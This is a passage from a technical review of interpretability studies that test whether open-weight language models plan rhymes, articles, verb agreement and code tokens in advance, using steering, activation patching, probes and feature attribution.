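Most of the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes comes from one couplet, and outsiders can't download the model's weights. Two studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models, using methods much simpler than transcoders. Maar and colleagues steered the rhymes of 23 models, and Nicole Ma and Nick Rui patched activations in 14 models in *Where's the Plan?* Both teams could redirect the rhyme in almost every model by changing the activation at the last word of the first line, but in very few by changing it at the line break. The last-word result is hard to interpret because that word also carries the sound the model has to match.

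On his grant page at Manifund, a funding site, Jim Maar justified the project by saying that Anthropic's evidence was thin. He later reported computing costs of 600 to 800 dollars. Neel Nanda, who advised the project and became a co-author, commented on the page that it was "not going to be ground breaking", but that results from very fancy techniques are worth reproducing with very simple ones.

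### One vector at one token

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They tested Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All but one came in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

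To redirect a couplet from one rhyme family to another, Maar and colleagues used the steering method from the first section, which adds 1.5 times the difference between the two families' mean activations. They computed each mean over the training lines at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and added the vector only there. Each model wrote 50 second lines for each test line. Maar and colleagues tried every layer with both tokens and reported the best combination for each model and pair of families. This selection slightly overstates the method's success, but it can't explain effects this large. Steered models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the right one without steering.

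Gemma-2-9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In the most capable models, a vector computed from a single pair of lines could be enough to change the rhyme.

The results probably don't depend on the words in a rhyme family sharing their last token, which would let the vector work by merely swapping one token for another. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyme words, depending on the model family, are single tokens, and the results barely changed when Maar and colleagues kept only the test lines whose last word is a single token in every model.

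### Removing the first line

A model could change the last word of a line without having prepared for it in the earlier words. Maar and colleagues test for preparation by having the model regenerate the last word. They take a second line that the model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", delete "trick", and give the model the rest of that line without the first line of the couplet. The prompt then doesn't show that the line belongs to a couplet or what it should rhyme with. If the model still tends to finish with an "-ick" word, the earlier words in the line must lead towards one.

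The chance level was the average rate at which the regenerated word fell into one of the other families. Every model scored above chance. In the same test on steered lines, the model had to complete lines such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with no vector and no mention of a bird's wing in the prompt. The regenerated word fell into the target family for steered lines about as often as it fell into the original family for ordinary lines.

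This doesn't show how early the preparation began, since a single word like "golden" might account for most of the effect. To find out, Maar and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without steering at each token of the same second line. When they steered one couplet from "-ee" to "-ight", Gemma-3-27B's most probable next word after "Now", the first word of the line, changed from "it" to "all". The overall predictions were still similar at that point and diverged clearly only at a later comma.

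Models that rhymed better also tended to show earlier effects. But where a model already rhymed reliably, earlier effects weren't associated with better rhymes. Sometimes the model produced a suitable rhyme word before the line would naturally end.

### The last word and the line break

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's candidate rhymes, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. In those two models, it worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, though slightly less well than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues conjecture that some information bypasses the line break, because tokens in the second line can also attend directly to the unsteered last word.

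An experiment on Gemma-3-27B supports this. The model still rhymed well when the researchers blocked its attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. Its lines led to the rhyme most reliably when it could attend to both.

They also found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after a first line with that ending. It is inactive at the line break after the second line, even though that line ends in the same sound. So the model seems to represent the sound at the line break only when a rhyme is due, rather than always carrying it over from the preceding word. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B isn't active at line breaks, which fits the failure of steering at line breaks in that model.

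In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced how the rhyme reaches later words. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate weighted sums and so can read from different positions. They steered at the line break in layer 27, then looked at points around the middle of the second line where the predictions changed sharply. Two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, were especially important. Both attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break.

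To measure how much of the steering effect passes through these two heads, the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the heads' activations with those from the steered run. The numbers below are the score of the steered continuation's first token minus that of the unsteered continuation's first token, so a positive number means the model is more likely to produce the steered one.

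| Unsteered / steered continuation | No change | Two heads patched | Full steering | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "every trick" / "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "in vain" / "quite sick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "where true joy …" / "bathed in …" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "day and the night" / "the ages they sing" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the last couplet, patching the heads wasn't enough to reverse the model's preference. The researchers also chose places where steering had a large effect, so the range of 59% to 93% isn't an estimate for couplets in general. Still, the first row is good evidence of some form of backward planning, because patching the heads moves the model from "every" to "sun", and neither word has to rhyme with anything.

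The heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then convert what the heads have copied into particular words. (Hanna and Ameisen suspect that heads in Qwen-3 look back in a similar way when a rhyme is due.)

### Probing for the rhyme at the line break

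A model's activations at the line break could encode the rhyme even if steering there has no effect. To test this, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. They then trained linear probes on single activations to predict the word each model had used for its rhyme. They mainly measured how often that word was among the probe's top five predictions.

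The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes mentioned earlier predicted words that far ahead.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the first line greatly narrows the possible rhymes and a few common words end many couplets. A probe that could detect only the sound "-ight" might put "night", "light" and "bright" in its top five and often be right, so its success wouldn't show that the model had chosen a word.

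Comparing positions within the couplet is more informative. Probes at the first line's last word and at the line break are more accurate than probes at tokens in the second line, even though the second-line tokens are closer to the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured the gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token after it. In Gemma 3, the gap rose steadily from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family.

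Larger models hold more information about the rhyme at the line break, but Ma and Rui point out that this information may just be the previous word's sound, picked up by attention and never used.

### Patching one rhyme into another

To test whether the model uses the rhyme information in its activations, Ma and Rui built five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and both prompts begin the second line with "and hoped that". The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the "fear" prompt, and sampled 20 completions. One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". Because the prompts fix the second line's opening words, the experiment can only detect effects on how the line ends.

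At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer had the most effect at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). In every other model, the interval for the best layer reached no higher than 21%. The table gives the results when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

| Model | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
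|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Disrupting the model doesn't seem to be enough to produce these changes. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word's activation with zeros, or with an activation from a sentence about the weather, the model still almost never produced the other rhyme.

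The sample is very small, though. Each figure is based on 100 completions from only five pairs of prompts, and completions of the same prompt aren't independent. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the rate ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another. Ma and Rui were right to calculate the 48% to 78% interval by resampling whole pairs, but five pairs can't represent English rhymes very well.

Their own steering experiment strengthens the basic result. It used ten rhyme families, with 100 training prompts for each family and 20 held-out prompts for each pair of families. Steering at the line break succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B and had no visible effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues had also found that the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B, using different prompts.

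### The handoff near layer 30

Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and the position that controls the rhyme changes about halfway through them, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff. Patching the last word works well in early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work.

In one plausible sequence, information about the rhyme is at "fright" in the early layers, and attention at the line break copies it from there around layers 28 to 30. Changing "fright" before the copying would change what the line break receives. Changing it afterward would have little effect, because the later words would get the rhyme from the line break.

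To find the attention heads responsible, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best layer.

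A stricter version of the experiment isolates the route through these heads. The researchers first changed only the last word and recorded what the five heads wrote to the line break. They then inserted just those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The other rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% figure is uncertain, since the interval around it extends past 100%, and all of these results come from the same five pairs of prompts. Adding more heads reduced the effect, to 32% with fifteen heads.

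These heads do a different job from the two in Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui's heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break, while Maar and colleagues' heads carry it from the end of the first line to the words of the second line.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the first line's last word remained effective in the later layers, so the second line's tokens apparently get the rhyme from that word throughout. The line break might still contribute, because changing it may not alter the output if later tokens can get the rhyme from either place but rely mainly on the last word.

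Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma-2-9B does, but Gemma-3-12B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B don't. The way models split text into tokens doesn't explain it either. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and the line break into one token, but Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B both separate them, and only the 27B model uses the line break.

Small models give less consistent results. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried six methods on Gemma-2-2B, including mean-difference steering and activation patching, and none redirected the rhyme. The same steering method did turn "Paris" into "Berlin" on a factual question, with a probability of 39%. However, Jacopin's prompts differed considerably from those of Maar and colleagues. They contained a complete couplet, then a third line and most of a fourth, and the model never rhymed without that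 first couplet.

Jacopin changed the rhyme by injecting transcoder features at the last token of the prompt. In one example, the probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46%. But the rhyme was the next word, so an improvising model would respond the same way. In later tests, injecting features at the line break had no effect in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B.

### A plan or a remembered sound

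Maar and colleagues reason that if an earlier position held no representation of a coming rhyme, changing that position couldn't predictably change the rhyme. But the last word of the first line always carries information that matters for the rhyme, namely its own sound. A model could write its second line with no target, then attend back to "pain" at the final position and choose a word that rhymes with it. If a researcher steered "pain" towards "sick", this model would end the line with an "-ick" rhyme without having planned it.

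Some of Ma and Rui's successful patches do nearly the same thing as typing a different word into the prompt. One patch changed "dark" to "night" in the first layer, where the activation still largely represents the word itself, and the model wrote "and then she saw a strange and eerie light". This confirms what we already knew, that Gemma-3-27B rhymes with the word it has read.

Maar and colleagues' looser definition counts a remembered sound as forward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen's does not. Last-word steering alone therefore can't show that 23 models choose a rhyme before writing the line.

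The regeneration test rules out the simplest form of improvisation, in which a model looks up the rhyme sound only at the last position. The sound would not affect the earlier words in such a model's lines. With the first line removed, its unfinished lines would therefore lead to the target rhyme family no more often than to any other. In all the models, the unfinished lines led to the target family more often than to other families.

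Topic could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, so the second line may mention stars and then "light" even if rhyme plays no part. Steering helps separate topic from rhyme, because the first line keeps its original topic while the rhyme changes. But the vector is an average over lines that end in "-ight" words, which presumably mention light and night more than most lines do, so adding it may push the model towards those subjects as well as that sound. Maar and colleagues balanced the training lines so that no single ending dominated, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

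The test also doesn't show when the model selects the rhyming word. The model could store only the sound at the end of the first line, retrieve it halfway through the second, select "light" at that point, and write "bathed in a golden" to lead up to it. That would still be planning, and it would contradict the next-token-only reading, but the plan would have formed a few words before the rhyme. The two heads in Gemma-2-9B fit this account well, since they retrieve information from the first line mainly near the end of the second.

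Steering at the line break avoids part of the objection, because a line break has no sound of its own, but it can still hold a copied sound. Three of the five heads in Gemma-3-27B read almost entirely from the last word, and Ma and Rui found that patching MLPs at the line break didn't change the rhyme. If the model picked a particular rhyme word at the line break, we might expect the MLPs there to be involved. It seems at least as likely that the model copied a sound to the line break, although it could also have picked the rhyme word earlier and copied that word instead.

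Steering between two words that rhyme with each other is a better test, because the sound stays the same. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light". They collected first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, computed the steering vector at the line break, and applied it after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. These effects were smaller than those from steering between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

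The result for Gemma-3-27B is probably the best evidence in either study that a model's activations at a line break can encode more than a rhyme sound. But it comes from a single test line, and only a handful of prompts suggested their word strongly enough for the researchers to use them in the vector. The first lines that suggest "night" may also differ in topic from those that suggest "light".

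### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Maar and colleagues also tested planning in answers to questions, using pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". Each question pointed to a noun without naming it. They computed steering vectors from 13 questions per noun and steered at a single token near the end of a new question.

In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a", such as from "elephant" to "whale", made "an" less common and "a" more common. Steering the other way had the opposite effect. The model chooses the article before it writes the noun, so this looks like backward planning. The nouns were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one animal, steering towards the other produced it only a fraction as often as a question about that other animal would. Steering worked better on neutral questions,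 such as which large mammal is endangered.

The vector may well change what question the model represents, just as last-word steering may change only the remembered sound. But this is a weaker objection to the evidence for planning here, because a model that represents a question about whales still has to get from the question to the noun before it can choose "a". A stronger objection is that the vector may carry information about the article directly, in which case the article could change without any plan for the noun.

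A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B bears on this possibility. The researchers asked questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number. On questions with the answer 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to 1 in 9.0%. For the question about keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt, the model never answered 1. The change of verb therefore can't explain the change of number, and the steering vector seems to have carried something about the answer.

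Steering in the other direction changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so the vector seems to have affected the grammar but not the answer. The test used only ten questions for each answer. If the question about keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all the changes from "are" to "is", since a rate of 93% on one question in ten adds 9.3 percentage points to the average.

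## Feature circuits for planning in Qwen-3 and Gemma-2

The steering experiments on "a" and "an" did not show whether the vector changed the planned noun or only the article. Two studies looked for the noun itself by breaking down the activations of open models into features. Hanna and Ameisen traced the article to features for the noun in Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found that this kind of planning becomes more reliable with size. Nainani and colleagues built a general test for planned words, applied it to Gemma-2-2B, and found planning in some programming tasks but none in the carrot couplet.

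### An "accountant" feature and the word "an"

In Hanna and Ameisen's main task, the prompt describes a noun without naming it, so the model can't copy the noun from the prompt as it could the sound of a rhyme. One prompt gives a completed example about a biologist and continues with "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant". Because the article comes first, a model that works out the noun only on reaching it should fall back on the more common article, "a".

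The dataset contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each article, meaning the share of prompts requiring that article for which the model predicted it. For "a", recall was above 0.8 in every model. For "an", only the 14B model exceeded 0.8. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

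Models generally produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time when Hanna and Ameisen put the correct article in the prompt, so the failures weren't mainly due to an inability to produce the noun. With the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, which gives phrases like "a accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the plan for the noun was strong enough to persist despite the wrong article. But a model that selected the noun only after the article, and was little affected by which article it was, would make the same mistake.

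To find out how the 14B model arrives at "an", they built attribution graphs with transcoders that each imitate a single layer's MLP. (Neuronpedia's review reports that cross-layer transcoders, which Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku, generally do better, though not dramatically.) In the graph for the accountant prompt:

1. The description activates features for accounting at "is", the last token of the prompt.
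2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its beginning, "acc".
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The probability of "an" as the next token rises.

The accounting features seem to represent the word in general, not specifically a word the model is about to write. The same was true of Haiku's "rabbit" features.

### Changing the planning features

Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to choose which planning features to intervene on in each example. A feature had to be active at "is", and it had to either promote the planned word or have that word in five of the ten texts that activate it most. They set these features' activations to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

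Zeroing the noun's features made "an" less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, but neither had much effect when the answer was "a". The models apparently write "a" by default and need the noun's features only to write "an" instead. A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence of planning, and "a" is the answer in about three quarters of the test.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they have a connection from noun to article, though they often fail to use it. The number of active planning features may explain this failure. The table summarizes these counts and includes results from a second task on "is" and "are".

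| Qwen-3 model | Choosing "an" | Choosing "is" | Planning features active when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always wrote "a" | Failed | Very few |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance | Many when the model was right, notably fewer when it was wrong |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Perfect | Many when the model was right, notably fewer when it was wrong |
| 14B | Recall above 0.8 | Perfect | Many in both cases |

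The counts depend partly on how well each transcoder captures its model, so they are less reliable than the recall figures, which don't involve a transcoder.

These interventions could have worked without intermediate steps. Each feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and the vector for "accountant" might happen to resemble the one that raises the score of "an". A general tendency to write some article at this point would then be enough to produce the right one. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding the model's other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct route to the output. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them made the article worse as often as better. So most of the effect passes through other features, as the graph indicates.

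They also steered with the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. The noun features therefore don't simply promote an article regardless of context, which was the main worry about steering vectors in this task. The models seem to have learned to use the planned noun to choose an article when the context calls for one.

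The distance is very short, because the noun comes immediately after the article. One could say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and has only started to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose the correct verb in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible unit.

### The right number after the wrong verb

In the verb task, the model continues a prompt in which, for example, there were 2 cats and 1 went away. The prompt ends with "Now, there", and the correct next word is "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. The 360 prompts use every pair of numbers from 1 to 9 that leaves a positive answer, so only about 80 should need "is". The models ran with written reasoning switched off.

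Small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number every time. When they supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number almost every time, in sentences such as "there are 1 dog". These models can work out the number when they reach its position, but they don't use it to choose the verb before it, which is close to what improvisation predicts.

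The 14B and 32B models, by contrast, were much less accurate after the wrong verb and tended to answer 1 if the prompt contained "is", even when more than one animal remained. In the similar experiment by Maar and colleagues, a typed "is" never led Gemma-3-27B to answer 1. In the larger Qwen-3 models, then, the verb can affect the number as well as the number affecting the verb, so a match between them doesn't show which the model determined first.

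The interventions are more informative. Features for "1" activate features that promote "is", and zeroing them made "is" less likely, while boosting them made it more likely. Planning features were easier to find for answers of 1 to 3 than for larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen don't know whether the models lack features for the larger numbers or the transcoders missed them.

### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

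The same approach mostly failed in Spanish. Given a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles, the model should write "el" before "pulpo" (octopus), because the noun is masculine. Recall of the feminine article "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect. The models had few such features, and those they had responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 isn't very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

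Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, as when English speakers say "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that lead to ten different measure words. For each pair of sentences, they turned down the first sentence's planning features, added the second's, and checked whether the model switched to the second's measure word. The success rate rose with model size, from 20% to 52.2%. Blocking the indirect routes roughly halved the effect, so the direct route matters more for measure words than for "an". Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the noun's features may promote them directly. Ten sentences are too few to support general claims about Chinese, but the results suggest that the method's findings are not specific to English articles.

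### Going back for the rhyme

Couplets require the model to plan over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Each model they tested then wrote a second line for each, choosing the most probable token at every step. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees", the 4B model wrote "Singing the hush of a summer breeze", while the 0.6B model ended its line with "the water's edge".

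They then built graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model, working back from the rhyme word. In one example, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its graph shows little sign of the rhyme early in the second line. The steps that lead to "laid" begin about halfway through:

1. Features for the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
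2. Attention turns to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line.
3. Attention copies features for the "-ayed" sound from there into the second line.
4. These features stay active until the model writes "laid", after which end-of-line features lead it to stop.

The graph can't show why the model attends to the first line when it does, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the two kinds of line-end feature. The table gives their results for models larger than 0.6B, on couplets that rhymed without intervention.

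| Features changed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of line, multiplied by 5 | Early in the second line | The line ends too soon |
| End of line, multiplied by −5 | After the completed second line | The line runs on |
| End of line, multiplied by −5 | End of the first line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Near end of line, multiplied by 5 | Early in the second line | The rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
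| Near end of line, multiplied by −5 | Throughout the second line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |

The text generally stayed fluent when the rhymes failed, so the interventions weren't just breaking the models. Boosting the near-end features sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Hanna and Ameisen also blocked the five attention heads that these features affected most from attending to the end of the first line. This reduced rhyming too, but by less.

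In this account, the model retrieves a rhyme sound when it needs one. This agrees with *Where's the Plan?*, which used patching and found that Qwen-3 models depend on the first line's last word throughout the second line. In Haiku's graph for the carrot couplet, by contrast, candidate rhyme words were already present at the line break.

### Whether the steered line suits its new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for that line's rhyme sound by −3 and added features from a couplet with a different rhyme sound, at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% when matching vowels alone counted as a rhyme.

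The 40% may understate how much these features control. Qwen-3 often represents a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the rule for finding them missed many. The Neuronpedia review describes a similar case, where a rhyme for "bent" involved features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as dedicated rhyme features. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model combines such imprecise features or the transcoder splits up a simpler representation. Either way, suppressing only some of the features leaves part of the original rhyme in place.

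Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme easier to reach, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with both lines, which suggests that the earlier changes didn't help set it up.

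When they gave the model the steered line with steering turned off, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. With the original line, the rate was close to 100%, but that comparison is unfair because they had selected couplets in which the model had rhymed with exactly those words.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets but shows no strong backward planning. The claim of forward planning goes further than the evidence, because the planned "concept" may be only a remembered sound, and none of the features show that the model chose "laid" in advance.

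The negative result has a weakness too. The first line stays in the prompt during the test, so the model can look back at it near the end of the next line and find a rhyme that fits almost any wording. This would make a small amount of preparation hard to detect. The regeneration test of Maar and colleagues, which removes the first line, found some preparation in every model, including Qwen-3. The two results could both be right if the wording of the new line makes the rhyme somewhat easier to predict, but the model relies mostly on looking back at the first line.

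### Steering ordinary prose towards a word

A minority of the 14B model's couplet circuits contained features for a specific upcoming word. In one, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen wondered whether the model uses such features to plan short phrases, even if it doesn't plan the whole line.

They tested this on fragments of children's stories, where the model had no particular reason to plan. For each model, they took the ten words with the most such features and multiplied those features by 3, 5 or 7 while the model continued the story. An output counted as a success if it contained the word, the text up to the word made sense, and the preceding words had changed to suit it. Claude judged whether the text made sense, and the researchers checked the changes by hand.

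In one unsteered story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". Boosting the "night" features changed this to "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models did this more often, but even in the 14B model only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions. The result was also sensitive to steering strength, and steering too strongly made the model write the target word where it didn't fit.

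Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features promote common phrases that end in the word. That would count as backward planning by their definition, since a representation of "night" leads the model to write "in the". But it is a limited kind, because a model could do it using stored phrases, without working out how to get from the current sentence to an arbitrary word. Because the researchers supplied the target, the experiment is better evidence of what the model can do with a planned word than of how often it plans one.

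### Why planning might grow with size

The trend with size appears in several measurements that don't all share the same weaknesses. Larger Qwen-3 models choose "an" and "is" more reliably, switch Chinese measure words more often, follow a steered rhyme better, and adapt their prose more to a steered word. The behavioural evidence doesn't depend on transcoders. But all the evidence for the trend comes from one family of models, and the circuit analysis stops at 14B, the largest size with transcoders available.

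Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is based on how much a model has to learn in order to plan. It has to represent the later word and also learn how that word should affect the ones before it, which differs from task to task. What a model learns about articles, for example, doesn't help it write towards a rhyme. They expect training to first find ways of lowering the loss that need less capacity, and to produce planning only in models with capacity to spare, starting with cases that are common in the training data. This would explain why the 14B model plans its articles but not its couplets. It also means that planning would develop task by task, rather than through a general mechanism that appears at some model size.

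Hanna and Ameisen add that teacher forcing, the suggested cause of a similar failure in the star-graph experiments, may weaken the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might increase the pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own "a". They didn't test either idea. A comparison of Qwen-3's base and instruction-tuned versions gives mixed evidence about later training. The base models were slightly better at "an", so that ability can't come from later training, but only the instruction-tuned models became good at "is". Hanna and Ameisen think the improvement at "is" came from instruction tuning's emphasis on mathematics.

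### Two criteria and a search

Hanna and Ameisen knew in advance which word each prompt was meant to elicit. Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that would find planned tokens in any text, at any distance. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct an activation from features. Theirs came ready-made from a public collection called GemmaScope, which has one for the output of each MLP in Gemma-2-2B. Let d be the direction a feature adds to the residual stream. For the feature to count as planning a later token while the model is predicting the next one, it has to meet two criteria:

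- **Future-token encoding.** Applying the model's unembedding step to d puts the later token among the top K results.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting α·d at an earlier position, for some positive α, changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the target, and removes the target from the text.

Checking every feature this way would be far too expensive. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens would need over 40 million tests. (Nainani and colleagues give 4.2 million, which looks like a slip.) Their pipeline narrows the search in stages:

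1. Find a set of features that can preserve at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token when all others are zeroed. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position.
2. Keep those that meet the first criterion for some later token, and group the ones that share a layer, a position and a target. A group contains about 50 on average.
3. Steer against each whole group and check the second criterion.
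4. In the groups that pass, work backwards to find the earliest position at which the intervention still removes the target.
5. Test the remaining features immediately before the target. If a feature matters only there, label it improvisation.

Even with these savings, the experiments took about 250 hours of GPU time, nearly all of it for the steering.

### "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit"

Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues ran their pipeline on every prediction before "habit" but found nothing that met both criteria.

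Nainani and colleagues then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. Some features responded to fragments of sound, such as "/et/", and others to words about compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the final position. Their working hypothesis is that sound and meaning combine at that position to select the word. This is roughly the parallel-paths account that Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Haiku.

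Jacopin later found similar results in the same small model, Gemma-2-2B. He injected features for new rhymes at each position in turn, and in 95 of 136 tests the new word became most likely when he injected them at the last token of the prompt. He first called this position the planning site, but renamed it the "commitment site" after finding that the line break had no effect. Together, the two studies make a hidden plan in the model less likely, though both depend on features that a dictionary has isolated.

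Gemma-2-2B is a different model from Haiku and wrote a different line. Much larger open models also differ in whether the line break matters. The Gemma result therefore does not count as a failed replication of the Haiku result.

### Sorting tuples and other programming tasks

Nainani and colleagues then used short Python exercises with automatic tests, taking the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved. The pipeline labelled 13 of them as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled. Within a single task, the model could plan for one token and improvise another.

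In the first example, the model has to write code that sorts a list of pairs, such as ('English', 88), by the second value. After `return sorted(marks`, it writes `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the `1` picks out the second value. A feature that promotes "1" is already active at "sorted" when the model predicts the comma. When the researchers suppressed the "1" features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, so the function sorted by the first value and failed the tests.

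Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning the "1". This is a natural reading, since the comma is needed only if something follows it, but the second criterion supports it less than it seems to. Once the model closes the bracket, it doesn't write the rest of the line, including the "1", so any feature that helps predict the comma would pass this part of the test. A better check would be to suppress the "1" features, insert the comma manually, and see whether the model still sorts by the second value.

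The problem is clearer in another example, where the model is asked for the nth tetrahedral number and writes `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Nainani and colleagues report that the model was planning the "2" from as early as the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions read "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", so "find" comes before any mention of what to find. Because of the causal mask, the activation there can't contain a plan for this formula. The feature may affect the output in some other way, but it meets the criteria without being a plan. It is also somewhat unclear what the researchers suppressed, since their appendix gives the steered token for this case as "1", which already appears in the prompt.

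Their most convincing example asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form. After the function's description, the model writes `digits.sort()` and then joins the digits in reverse order. A feature deep in the network, in layer 17, promotes "sort" and is active just before the model writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different but coherent program that loops through the list and returns the largest single digit. Suppression therefore changed the method and not only the punctuation, although "sort" was only two or three tokens away.

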